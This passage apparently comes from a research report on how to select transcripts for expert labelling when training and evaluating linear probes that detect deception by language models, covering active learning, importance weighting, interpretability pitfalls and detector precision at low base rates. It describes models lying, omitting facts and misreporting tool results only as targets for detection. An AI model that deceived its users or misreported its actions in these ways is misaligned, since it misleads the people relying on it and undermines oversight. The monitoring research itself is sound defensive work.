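The program samples every cluster in proportion to its size times the highest plausible share of wrong labels in it. After 50 honest labels and no deceptive ones, up to about 6 percent of a cluster could still be deceptive, so the program keeps sampling from it. On a dataset with seven classes, the smallest of which made up 0.014 percent of the data, this procedure found an example of every class with 880 labels.

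How well the method works depends on how closely the clusters match the labels. When Dasgupta and Hsu clustered newsgroup posts by raw word counts, the clusters were poor, and they had to represent the text in other ways. Transcripts may well cluster by topic, which would place an omission about a used car among honest answers about used cars. The method can also waste labels on a cluster that splitting can't improve. Suppose half the pool is in a cluster with 5 percent minority labels, and the other half is in a cluster that stays evenly mixed however finely the program splits it. The rule will assign the second cluster ten times as many labels, where they don't help, even if splitting the first could have removed all its errors.

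A simpler remedy is to reserve part of every batch for random transcripts. If 4 of the 20 transcripts in each batch are random, 18 rounds yield 72 random labels. These have only a 2.5 percent chance of missing a group that makes up 5 percent of the pool, but a 93 percent chance of missing all 100 of our omissions, which make up 0.1 percent. The team would need about 3,000 random labels to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one omission.

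Random labels can also reveal a missed cluster. The expert labels a random sample from the group of transcripts that the probe classifies as honest with high confidence, without seeing the probe's scores. If the expert labels 300 and finds them all honest, the team can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the transcripts in that group are deceptive. A sample of that size would expose the cluster in Dasgupta and Hsu's example, but it's too small to rule out a missed cluster in a pool where only 0.5 percent of transcripts are deceptive.

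### Weighting by the chance of selection

Finding some omissions may not be enough, because the many labels near the boundary can outvote them. Suppose a collection of 10,000 transcripts has the same four groups. The team labels each exaggeration with probability 0.4 and every other transcript with probability 0.02. On average, it gets these labels:

| Group | Transcripts | Labelled | Weight of each label | Total weight |
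|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest answers | 4,500 | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Quiet omissions | 500 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Honest exaggerations | 250 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Deceptive exaggerations | 250 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Blatant lies | 4,500 | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |

The learner's cutoff misclassifies the 10 labelled omissions, which are 2.6 percent of the 390 labels, while the better cutoff misclassifies the 100 honest exaggerations, which are 26 percent. Ordinary training therefore selects the worse cutoff even though the team has found omissions.

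The fourth column corrects this by weighting each transcript by 1 divided by its chance of selection. An omission had a 1 in 50 chance, so each labelled omission stands for 50 transcripts. The estimated error now equals the true error for both cutoffs, at 10 × 50 / 10,000 = 5 percent for the learner's cutoff and 100 × 2.5 / 10,000 = 2.5 percent for the better one.

Beygelzimer and colleagues built a learning method on these weights, called importance-weighted active learning. Transcripts arrive one at a time, and the learner gives transcript t a probability pₜ of being labelled, which is larger when the classifiers still under consideration disagree more about it. A biased coin then decides. If Qₜ is 1 when the expert labels the transcript and 0 otherwise, the estimated loss of a classifier h after T transcripts is

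L(h) = (1/T) Σ (Qₜ / pₜ) ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ)

where ℓ is the loss on a single transcript. Each transcript contributes ℓ/pₜ with probability pₜ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is ℓ, just as if the expert had labelled everything. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the learner eventually finds the best classifier in its class, provided that pₜ never falls below some minimum. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) still relies on such a minimum.

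This weighting makes the estimate less stable. If the team in our example had labelled everything except exaggerations with probability 0.002, it would have found one omission on average, with a weight of 500. About 37 percent of the time it would have found none, and the worse cutoff would have looked perfect. In the worst case, the method needs 2/p² times as many labels as random labelling, where p is the minimum probability, or 5,000 times as many for p = 0.02. But Beygelzimer and colleagues' own rule for setting the probabilities guarantees that the learner never needs many more labels than it would with random labelling.

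### Weights for a fixed pool

A team with a fixed pool doesn't label the same transcript twice, so the chances of selection change after every label, and plain 1/p weights no longer give the right average. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for this case. Their estimator is called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator). For a pool of N transcripts and M labels, the weight of the m-th label is

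vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1 )

where qₘ is the probability with which the rule picked that transcript from those still unlabelled. If the rule picks at random, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), the bracket is zero and every weight is 1. With our pool and 400 labels, a transcript that was ten times as likely to be picked as under random choice gets a weight of about 0.1. One that was five times less likely gets a weight of about 5.

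These weights remove the bias only if every unlabelled transcript has some chance of being picked at each step. Ordinary uncertainty sampling always picks the most uncertain transcript, so the others have no chance, and weighting can't correct for that afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a transcript at random with a small probability and taking the most uncertain one otherwise. Their alternative is to turn the uncertainty scores into probabilities, so that uncertain transcripts are more likely to be picked but many others still have a reasonable chance.

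The first option can waste most of the labels. Suppose each of the 400 picks is random with probability 0.2. A transcript from the top of the ranking had a qₘ of about 0.8, so its weight is less than 0.004. The 80 or so random picks have weights of about 5 and make up more than 99 percent of the total weight, so the correction in effect discards the 320 chosen labels. Turning scores into probabilities avoids this if the probabilities don't differ too much.

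The team should record each qₘ when it selects the examples, because reconstructing the weights later may not work. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) reports that one method for estimating them made no correction after uncertainty sampling.

### When the correction makes a classifier worse

Farquhar and colleagues expected a model trained with the LURE weights to do better on new data. Linear regression did, and it came close to the best possible result with few labels. They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias and made the estimated loss less variable, but the network's accuracy on new digits fell slightly. Other versions of the experiment gave similar results or no difference.

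They attribute this to two errors cancelling out. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Actively chosen examples are harder than average, which raises the training loss. Suppose the true loss is 10, overfitting lowers the training loss by 4 and selection raises it by 3. The uncorrected figure is 9, which is close to the true loss, but correcting for selection alone gives 6. In linear regression there was little overfitting to offset, so removing the selection bias clearly helped.

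*Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) repeated the comparison on handwritten digits and also found that the correction lowered a neural network's accuracy. Its own method, which accounts for how each choice depends on earlier labels, raised accuracy. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) calls the bias "ill-addressed" in that field and warns that reweighting is less straightforward in models with more parameters than data points.

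A deception probe is linear and has far more parameters than labels. How importance weights affect it depends on whether it can fit all its labels. According to *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), the weights lose their effect when a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly. Training then moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, regardless of which examples have large weights. Penalising large parameters restores some of the effect.

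Our probe can almost always separate its 400 labelled examples perfectly, so the LURE weights will probably have little effect unless the penalty is strong. A large group of examples is also less likely to outweigh a small one, because such a probe can fit 10 omissions and 200 exaggerations at once. Whether the training set contains any omissions matters more. The weights should help a probe restricted to 20 directions, which can't fit every example. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the correction to have more effect when the classes are very unequal in size, as they are in our pool.

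The team can check whether the correction weights change what a probe learns by training one probe with them and one without, then comparing both on a random sample that neither used. If the probes hardly differ, the team should work on coverage instead.

### Questions that the classifier can't learn to answer

A rule that selects difficult transcripts will also select impossible ones. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection rules on models that answer questions about photographs. All eight favoured questions the models never learned to answer. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture or knowing what a symbol on a car meant. Others had no single answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

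Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers, because no single question looks odd but together they differ from the rest. These outliers made up 25 to 30 percent of the data. Uncertainty sampling selects them because the model has low confidence in every answer, and BALD selects them because different versions of the model disagree. Core-set selection selects them because they look unlike the questions already labelled, and they continue to look that way because the model learns nothing useful from them.

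To find the outliers, the researchers used dataset maps, which plot the average probability a model gives to each example's correct answer during training against how much that probability varies. The probability typically moves around for useful examples, but starts low and stays low for examples the model fails to learn. When the researchers removed the worst half of the pool by this measure, the selection rules needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. These results are good evidence that the outliers caused the problem, but removing them this way isn't a practical fix, because the map requires a label for every example in the pool.

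The counterpart in our pool would be transcripts that an expert has to mark as unclear. Choosing too many of them wastes labels and can give a false impression of the pool. Suppose 2 percent of transcripts are undecidable, and the selection rule is 20 times as likely to pick an undecidable transcript as a decidable one. Then 29 percent of the chosen transcripts will be undecidable, and the team may conclude that deception is usually impossible to judge. The team could catch this mistake by comparing the share of "unclear" verdicts among the chosen transcripts with the share in a random sample.

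The team can also make a map of its labelled transcripts alone. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise even a bad label, so the team should leave out a tenth of the labels at a time and record the probability the probe gives each label it hasn't seen. Transcripts whose labels get a low probability in every round are worth rechecking. They may be undecidable or mislabelled, or they may belong to a rare kind of deception, so deleting them automatically would be risky.

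Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth instead give irrelevant examples their own category and keep them in the training set, so that the classifier learns to recognise others like them. A team studying deception could also make "unclear" a third label. The expert's time on the first few unclear transcripts would not be wasted, because those labels could help the selection rule avoid others that are probably unclear.

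### Labels that suit the classifier that chose them

Expert labels chosen for one classifier may not suit another, which is a risk for a team that reuses them. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) measured this with three text classifiers: a linear support vector machine and two kinds of neural network. The researchers used uncertainty sampling to choose a training set with each classifier, then trained all three classifiers on each set.

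They did this on four datasets. With a fifth of the pool labelled, classifiers trained on examples they had chosen themselves beat those trained on random examples in 10 of 12 cases. Classifiers trained on examples another classifier had chosen did so in only 10 of 24. For example, one of the neural networks classified 67.2 percent of movie reviews correctly after training on random examples, but 65.1 percent after training on examples the linear classifier chose. All the differences were smaller than three percentage points. The effect depends on the task. When the researchers had models mark names in news text and similar documents, training on examples another model had chosen beat training on random ones in all four cases.

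The data's dependence on the probe used to select it is more serious when a team wants to know where a model represents deception. Suppose the team uses a probe on layer 20 to select the transcripts that are hardest for that probe to classify, then compares probes from several layers on those transcripts. Layer 20 will tend to look worst because the test set consists of its difficult cases. If the team instead trains the probes on the selected transcripts and tests them on random ones, layer 20 may have an unfair advantage. The team could mistake either result for a finding about the language model.

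To check for this, the team can train the later probe once on the chosen labels and once on an equal number of random ones, then test both versions on a separate random sample. The random set must be labelled too, which Lowell and colleagues remark defeats the purpose of active learning. The team can look for a warning sign without new labels by training probes on several layers from the same seed set and comparing the 20 transcripts each would select next. If the lists barely overlap, the labelled set will depend heavily on which probe selects it. The team could then alternate between probes when choosing transcripts.

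### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers make a similar mistake when they try to find out what a feature tracks. They usually run a large collection of text through the model, pick out the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. These inputs are also a selected sample, and researchers often draw conclusions that go far beyond them.

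A well-known example comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of BERT, an early language model from Google. The study examined neuron 221, one of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a sentence. The questions posted on Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used just one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing meaning for the neuron.

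To see how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron and 14 percent of the random sets, but also in 82 percent of the sets whose activations lay farthest along a random direction. A clear pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

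Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Trying to interpret random directions in the same way is an equally useful check and takes little work.

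Sampling from a feature's whole range of activations also helps us avoid misidentifying what it represents. Suppose a feature is active on 5,000 transcripts in our pool. The 20 with the strongest activations are all lies, but 50 drawn evenly from the rest of the range contain 2 lies and 48 sales pitches. The top 20 alone would suggest that the feature tracks deception, but with the other 50 labelled, it more likely tracks persuasion.

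Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a standard procedure that uses examples from a feature's whole range of activation. A language model is given the texts that activate the feature most strongly, some from each band of activation, and some on which the feature is inactive, and it writes a description of the feature. The model then uses this description to predict how strongly new texts activate the feature. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual ranks, so a description that fits only the extremes should score badly.

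Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that researchers still commonly describe features from the examples that activate them most strongly. They cite an influential early project in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8 out of 1 at predicting activations. Poor sampling only partly explains these low scores, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

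The best direct comparison of sampling ranges comes from a study of image models. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 describe the models' features using different sets of examples, then tested whether the descriptions identified new images that activated each feature. A score of 50 on this test is chance.

| Images | Strongest examples only | Best wider range |
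|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 63.6 | 69.9 |
| Satellite images | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| Computer-generated faces | 64.1 | 65.0 |

For the slides and satellite images, the best range covered the upper half or more of the activating examples. Meissen and colleagues explain that the strongest examples are often outliers. For instance, a feature for weakly stained tissue may respond most to an empty slide. The faces had no such outliers, and the best range for them was the top fifth. It isn't clear that the same ranges would be best for language models, but a pool of real transcripts probably resembles the slides more than the faces.

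Even if each feature's score is accurate, the average can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that features that are active more often tend to be harder to interpret. An ordinary average gives every feature equal weight, however often it is active. Suppose nine features are each active on 0.1 percent of texts and score 0.9, while a tenth is active on 20 percent and scores 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.82, but the average weighted by how often each feature is active is 0.13.

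## Whether selective labelling beats random choice when deception is rare

Choosing which transcripts to label takes effort and can distort what a probe learns, so it is worthwhile only if it saves many labels. Five recent studies compared selection rules with random choice, and their results range from a modest gain to a clear loss. None of the studies was about deception, and where the share of relevant examples is known, it was more than ten times the 0.5 percent in our pool.

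### Five comparisons with random choice

The clearest saving in labels comes from *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). *TRACE* inserted one fault into each record of an agent doing simulated household tasks, for example by moving an object the agent would need later or by locking the fridge. A classifier then had to identify which part of the system was affected, who was responsible and what had caused the fault. It was scored by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. The classifier reached 0.65 after 300 labels with uncertainty sampling and after 400 with random choice. The two curves then converged near 0.66.

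This 25 percent saving is weak evidence about finding rare cases. Every record in the pool contained a fault, and the five main kinds were about equally common, so the classifier only had to tell known faults apart. The labels were also unusually accurate, because the program that inserted each fault recorded it.

Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (*Prioritize, Don't Decide*, 2026) audited a tool that helps committees decide which job applications to read first. They simulated labelling on 300 synthetic CVs, of which half were relevant to the vacancy and 75 were in the top tier. Across six budgets from 12 to 120 labels, uncertainty sampling picked only one top-tier CV, and 82 percent of its choices were irrelevant. After 120 labels it had found 22 relevant CVs, compared with about 60 for random choice.

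The resulting classifier was only slightly worse: its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true tiers, compared with 0.95 after random labelling. Part of that gap came from a safety rule in the tool, which mixed in a cruder score whenever one class made up less than a fifth of the labels. Uncertainty sampling chose so few relevant CVs that the rule applied throughout.

The effect on the committee's workload was worse. To find 95 percent of the relevant CVs, the committee would have to read 82 percent of all the CVs with uncertainty sampling, 69 percent with random labelling and 65 percent with no labelling at all. The 20 repetitions make this result look stronger than it is, because at 60 labels any two runs of uncertainty sampling shared 96 percent of their choices. It is still a useful warning for a team that wants to find deceptive transcripts as well as train a probe.

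*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to choose examples for training chatbots on preferences. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes that reply more likely. The active rule chose the prompts where the chatbot was most uncertain, then the pairs of replies between which its implied preference was strongest. Judges liked the resulting chatbots about as much as those trained on random pairs, although each round took about 20 times as long with the active rule. The active rule did protect one small model, Gemma 2B, from occasional collapses in its general abilities. Oh, Lee and colleagues suspect that random choice did well because nearly any pair of the model's own replies was informative. In our pool, where deception is rare, few examples are informative.

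Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth came closest to testing rare classes. In two of their three image tasks, only about 6 percent of randomly chosen images belonged to the classes of interest. With a fixed representation, the setting most relevant to a probe, EPIG raised accuracy from 92.8 to 98.5 percent on the easiest task, from 74.6 to 76.2 percent on the hardest, and from 74.7 to 77.8 percent on chest X-rays.

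Their results also show that collecting more positives isn't enough to improve accuracy. On the hardest task, with the representation updated during labelling, a rule called Cluster Margin found 6,503 images of interest among its 10,000 labels and reached an accuracy of 70.5 percent. Random choice found 609 but reached 77.1 percent. EPIG found 2,215 and reached 80.9 percent.

Gonsior and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, selection rule and other settings. Only margin sampling beat random choice overall, and on most of the 92 datasets the rules differed by less than 1 percent. With two labels, margin sampling ranks examples in the same order as the other common uncertainty measures, so its lead over them presumably comes from tasks with more classes or from differences in software. The researchers found that two implementations of the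 same rule could behave quite differently.

| Study | Task | Pool | Share of relevant examples | Labels | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuniga and colleagues | Identify faults in household tasks | 1,342 | About 20% for each main kind | 300 | Same score with 25% fewer labels |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Rank CVs | 200 | 50% | 120 | Slightly worse ranking, far fewer relevant CVs found |
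| Oh and colleagues | Train chatbots on preferences | 10,000 | No rare class | Equal for both | No reliable gain |
| Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth | Classify images | Tens of thousands | About 6% in two tasks | 500 to 10,000 | 1.6 to 5.8 points more accurate |
| Gonsior and colleagues | 92 classification tasks | 100 to 20,000 | Varied | Varied | Mostly within 1% |

A team with 400 labels should therefore expect little from uncertainty sampling once its probe works moderately well. These studies provide much less evidence about how to get a probe to that point. Gonsior and colleagues always started with one labelled example of every class, and Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth started their two rare-class tasks with two examples of each class of interest. The CV tool doesn't train a classifier until it has three relevant and three irrelevant CVs.

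### Starting without a deceptive example

As we saw, a seed set of 40 random transcripts will usually contain no deceptive ones. Some software will refuse to train a probe on a single class. If the team penalises large values of w and b by adding (λ/2)(‖w‖² + b²) to the training loss, there is a solution, and setting the derivative to zero gives

w = −(1/λ) Σ pᵢhᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled honest transcripts. The weights point directly away from a weighted average of the honest activations. The probe will therefore be least sure that a transcript is honest when its activations look least like that average, perhaps because the transcript is mostly code or in an unusual language.

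The formula doesn't depend on what deceptive transcripts look like, so the probe's uncertainty can indicate deception only to the extent that oddness does. If deceptive and honest transcripts are equally odd, the team will find 1.8 deceptive ones on average with the other 360 labels, and none 16 percent of the time, the same as with random labelling. If good lies tend to look ordinary, the team will do worse than random labelling.

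### Where the uncertain transcripts are

Uncertainty sampling can also fail with a good probe. Suppose the team trains one on FIBS, where half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. If the probe is well calibrated on that data, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to activations that are equally common in deceptive and honest transcripts. But honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones in our pool by 199 to 1, so only 1 in 200 of the transcripts at 0.5 will be deceptive, the same rate the team would get by choosing at random.

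It would do far better to label the transcripts with the highest scores. If the scores of deceptive and honest transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, the expert can expect to find this many deceptive ones:

| Method | Among 100 labels | Among 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.5 | 2 |
| Highest scores, AUROC 0.70 | 5 | 14 |
| Highest scores, AUROC 0.92 | 49 | 110 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.70, about what Hopkins and colleagues' detectors achieved on unfamiliar kinds of lie, would still find seven times as many deceptive transcripts as random choice. This estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, so the real gain could be smaller if the highest scores in a large pool belong to strange but honest transcripts.

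The team can also correct the probe for the base rate by subtracting ln 199, or about 5.3, from wᵀh + b before converting it to a probability. The transcripts with probabilities closest to 0.5 then rank near the top, so uncertainty sampling selects nearly the same transcripts as choosing the highest-scoring ones. The correction takes one line of code, but it only works if the team roughly knows the base rate.

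### Searching before labelling

Under all these rules, a program selects the examples and a person labels them. Mohammadi and colleagues cite *Inactive Learning?* (2010), by Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost, as early evidence that uncertainty sampling often fails to beat random choice in practice. In another paper that year, *Why Label When You Can Search?*, Attenberg and Provost proposed that when a class is very rare, people should look for examples of it themselves.

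In our pool, finding one deceptive transcript by random labelling takes 200 labels on average, or 20 hours at six minutes each. An expert who finds one every two hours by searching is ten times as fast. The expert might search the model's written reasoning for signs of concealment, or have a program list the transcripts in which a tool returned one result and the model reported another.

The team can also elicit deception by giving the model a reason to mislead someone and collecting its replies. This quickly produces on-policy examples of deception. But elicited lies may differ from those the model tells unprompted, so the team should keep the two groups separate and check whether a probe trained on one detects the other.

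Once the team has a working probe, it can pay people to find the probe's mistakes. Attenberg, Provost and Panos Ipeirotis tried this with a game, Beat the Machine, in which people earned money for examples that a classifier got wrong, and more if the classifier had been confident. For deception, the most valuable examples would be lies that the probe confidently scores as honest. Those could come from a cluster that uncertainty sampling would never query. A second expert should confirm each example before the team pays, because otherwise the easiest way to earn money is to submit sarcasm and other debatable cases.

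### Turning activations into text

A newer tool could help with the search. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate a model's activations into English. One language model reads the activations h and writes a short text, and another tries to reconstruct h from the text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as

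1 − cos(ĥ, h)

where ĥ is the reconstruction and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents equipped with this tool outperformed others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing its training data.

A team could run the tool at the end of each reply in the pool and pick out the transcripts whose explanations mention hiding, inventing or misleading. It could also ask an activation oracle whether each reply is misleading. Suppose such a tool flags half of the deceptive transcripts and 2 percent of the honest ones, which comes to 250 deceptive transcripts and 1,990 honest ones. Nearly nine in ten of the flags would be wrong, but an expert who labelled a random 400 of the flagged transcripts would find about 45 deceptive ones, compared with about 2 in a random 400 from the whole pool.

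### Checking the nominations

The team can't use the nominations as labels, partly because of the error rate and partly because an explanation can contain false claims and still allow a good reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) recounts a warning from the method's inventors that the training objective doesn't force the explanations to be faithful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found ways to reduce the number of false claims, but also found that extended training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

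Even a true explanation may not determine the right label either, since the model could well represent "the speaker is hiding something" while writing dialogue for a villain. The test may also be circular if the labels come from a tool that reads activations. A probe trained on the same activations may learn to imitate the tool, and a high AUROC would then mean only that the two agree.

The expert should therefore judge each nominated transcript using the team's written definition and separate evidence of what the model believed. They shouldn't see the explanation until they have decided. Mixing in some transcripts that nobody nominated also helps, so that a transcript's presence in the queue doesn't suggest an answer.

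Careful labelling can't recover deception that the search missed. Suppose again that 400 of the 500 deceptive transcripts are blatant lies and 100 are quiet omissions, and that the searcher is 20 times as likely to notice a given lie as a given omission. The first 100 finds will include only about one omission, whereas a representative sample of 100 would include 20. If the team trains a probe on these finds and uses it to search for more, the imbalance may get worse. Importance weights don't help, because nobody knows how likely a person's search was to find each transcript.

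This problem applies to every searcher, including a probe trained on someone else's data. The best protection is to combine searchers that work differently, since a program that compares tool results with replies will probably miss different examples from a person looking for suspicious reasoning.

### Learning from a handful of positives

Even a successful search may produce only a few confirmed examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how to train probes from so few. One task was to recognise spam emails, with up to 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives. The other used the MASK honesty benchmark, with 340 honest replies as negatives. The study compared probes trained on all the negatives with probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

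| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC from using all the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 |
| MASK | 1 to 10 | 0.055 |
| MASK | 50 to 150 | 0.007 |

These are averages over the five best-scoring kinds of probe, so they may be slightly flattering. The pattern makes sense, though. If a probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, the noise in each entry has a variance of

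σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is 0.40σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts it to 0.20σ², and further negatives can hardly reduce it, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the five positives. With 100 of each class the variance is only 0.02σ² to begin with, so halving it matters less.

The benefit did not clearly carry over when the researchers tested the email probes on text messages. Using all the negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 for 1 to 10 positives, but it lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate by 3 percentage points.

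Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At 10 or 20 times the original number, most kinds of probe got worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated emails. Some of the new emails were also very similar to one another. The researchers tested this only on spam, a much simpler concept than deception, and a model prompted for variations on a lie may change the setting but keep the same trick.

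*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the representation did not, on average, help probes learn from few labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each entry is supposed to correspond to one understandable concept. A probe could then use the few relevant entries instead of weighing thousands of activations. On 113 datasets, the paper added such probes to a set of five ordinary methods, chose whichever did best on validation data and scored it on new examples. The lack of average improvement held with anywhere from 2 to 1,024 training examples, and with positives making up 5 to 95 percent of them. The probes also generalised less well than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

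That is strong evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders when labels are scarce, although 5 percent is still ten times the base rate in our pool. Adding a suitable prompt looks more promising. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that probes were significantly more accurate on moderation, question answering and sentiment when the model first received a prompt about the task. They recommend using such a prompt with an ordinary activation probe if the extra compute is available.

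### Spending the 400 labels

The first lesson for our team is to avoid using expert labels on ordinary honest transcripts. If we draw 2,000 unlabelled transcripts at random and treat them all as honest, we will mislabel about 10. This shifts the honest group's average activations by a negligible 0.5 percent of the difference between the two classes' averages. The expert can then spend almost all their time on transcripts that might be deceptive.

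The team could begin by labelling 100 transcripts picked by each of three search methods: a probe trained on FIBS, a program that looks for misreported tool results, and a tool that turns activations into text. If one in ten of these transcripts is deceptive, the 300 labels will yield about 30 deceptive examples, compared with 1.5 from random choice. The other 270 are also useful, because they are honest transcripts that look deceptive, and the team can use them to train the probe to tell the difference. If a method's first 50 picks are all honest, the team should probably drop it, since a method with a true success rate of one in ten would do this badly only 0.5 percent of the time.

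The team could then train a probe on everything collected so far. It might use 60 of the remaining labels on high-scoring transcripts from parts of the pool that the searchers hadn't reached, and 40 on random transcripts. The random labels are unlikely to uncover deception, but the team could use them to check whether the probe's scores are badly wrong for ordinary transcripts. Uncertainty sampling becomes reasonable at this stage if the team corrects for the base rate, but it can't make much difference with so few labels left.

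### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared these approaches on deception probes at a realistic base rate. Researchers could do so without new expert labels by simulating the process on FIBS, hiding each label until a method selects its transcript. FIBS has about 81,500 transcripts without a knowing falsehood, so combining them with 410 that contain one would give a pool with a base rate of 0.5 percent.

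FIBS has an estimated labelling error rate of 0.74 percent. If the errors are evenly spread, about 600 of the transcripts labelled honest contain a falsehood, which is more than the 410 added on purpose. A good search method would find many of these, and they would be wrongly counted as false positives. The group would therefore need an expert to recheck the transcripts labelled honest that the methods select most often, or it could accept a base rate of 5 percent, at which the errors would matter much less.

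The experiment should compare at least five methods:

- random choice
- uncertainty sampling from a random seed set, even if that set contains no positives
- uncertainty sampling from a seed set with five positives, with and without the correction for the base rate
- labelling the highest scores from a probe trained on other families of transcripts
- a search by people who haven't seen the collection, with their search time charged to the budget

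The group would run each automated method many times with budgets of 100, 400 and 1,600 labels, train the same kind of probe on the results, and repeat this at base rates of 5 and 50 percent. It should record how many deceptive transcripts each method finds, how many families they come from, and how well the probe detects falsehoods in families not in the pool.

If uncertainty sampling does well only when it starts with positive examples, the seed set is limiting performance and the team should put its effort into search. Search could also find more deceptive transcripts than the other methods, yet produce a probe that does no better on the absent families than one trained on random labels. That would mean the searchers were finding only the kinds of deception they already had in mind, and the team would need more varied searchers before it needed more labels.

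## Choosing examples to measure how often a detector is wrong

Once a team has trained a detector, it needs to know what share of deceptive transcripts the detector misses and what share of honest ones it flags. The team can't measure this on the transcripts it chose for training, even if it held some of them back. Those picked by uncertainty sampling are unusually hard, so the error rate on them will be far too high. On transcripts found by searching for deception, the error rate can be too low. In the earlier example, the searchers' first 100 finds included only about one quiet omission, so a detector that catches every blatant lie and no omissions would catch about 99 percent of the finds, but only 80 percent of the deceptive transcripts in the pool.

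The team can still be selective about which transcripts it labels for the test, provided that every transcript has a known chance of selection and the team corrects for those chances with inverse-probability weights. The best way to select transcripts depends on which error rate the team wants to measure.

### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose the detector flags 95 percent of deceptive transcripts and 1 percent of honest ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate:

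| | Balanced test of 1,000 | Pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts flagged | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Honest transcripts flagged | 5 of 500 | 995 of 99,500 |
| Precision | 99% | 32% |

The AUROC is the same in both columns. If π is the base rate, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In our pool, increasing the detection rate to 100 percent would raise precision only from 32 to 33 percent, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 49 percent. To reach 90 percent precision, the detector could flag only about one in 1,900 honest transcripts.

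Published tests rarely show how a detector's precision changes with the share of positive examples. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in AI agents' records. In the test sets that contained both positive and negative examples, positives made up between 16 and 86 percent, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6 percent at a base rate of 2 percent.

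Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found the same problem when language models judged whether a reply was covertly manipulative. When half the replies were manipulative, GPT-4.1 caught 99 percent of cases of one kind of manipulation, with a precision of 82 percent. Those figures imply that it flagged about 22 percent of the clean replies. By the formula above, its precision would be about 19 percent at a base rate of 5 percent, and about 2 percent at our base rate.

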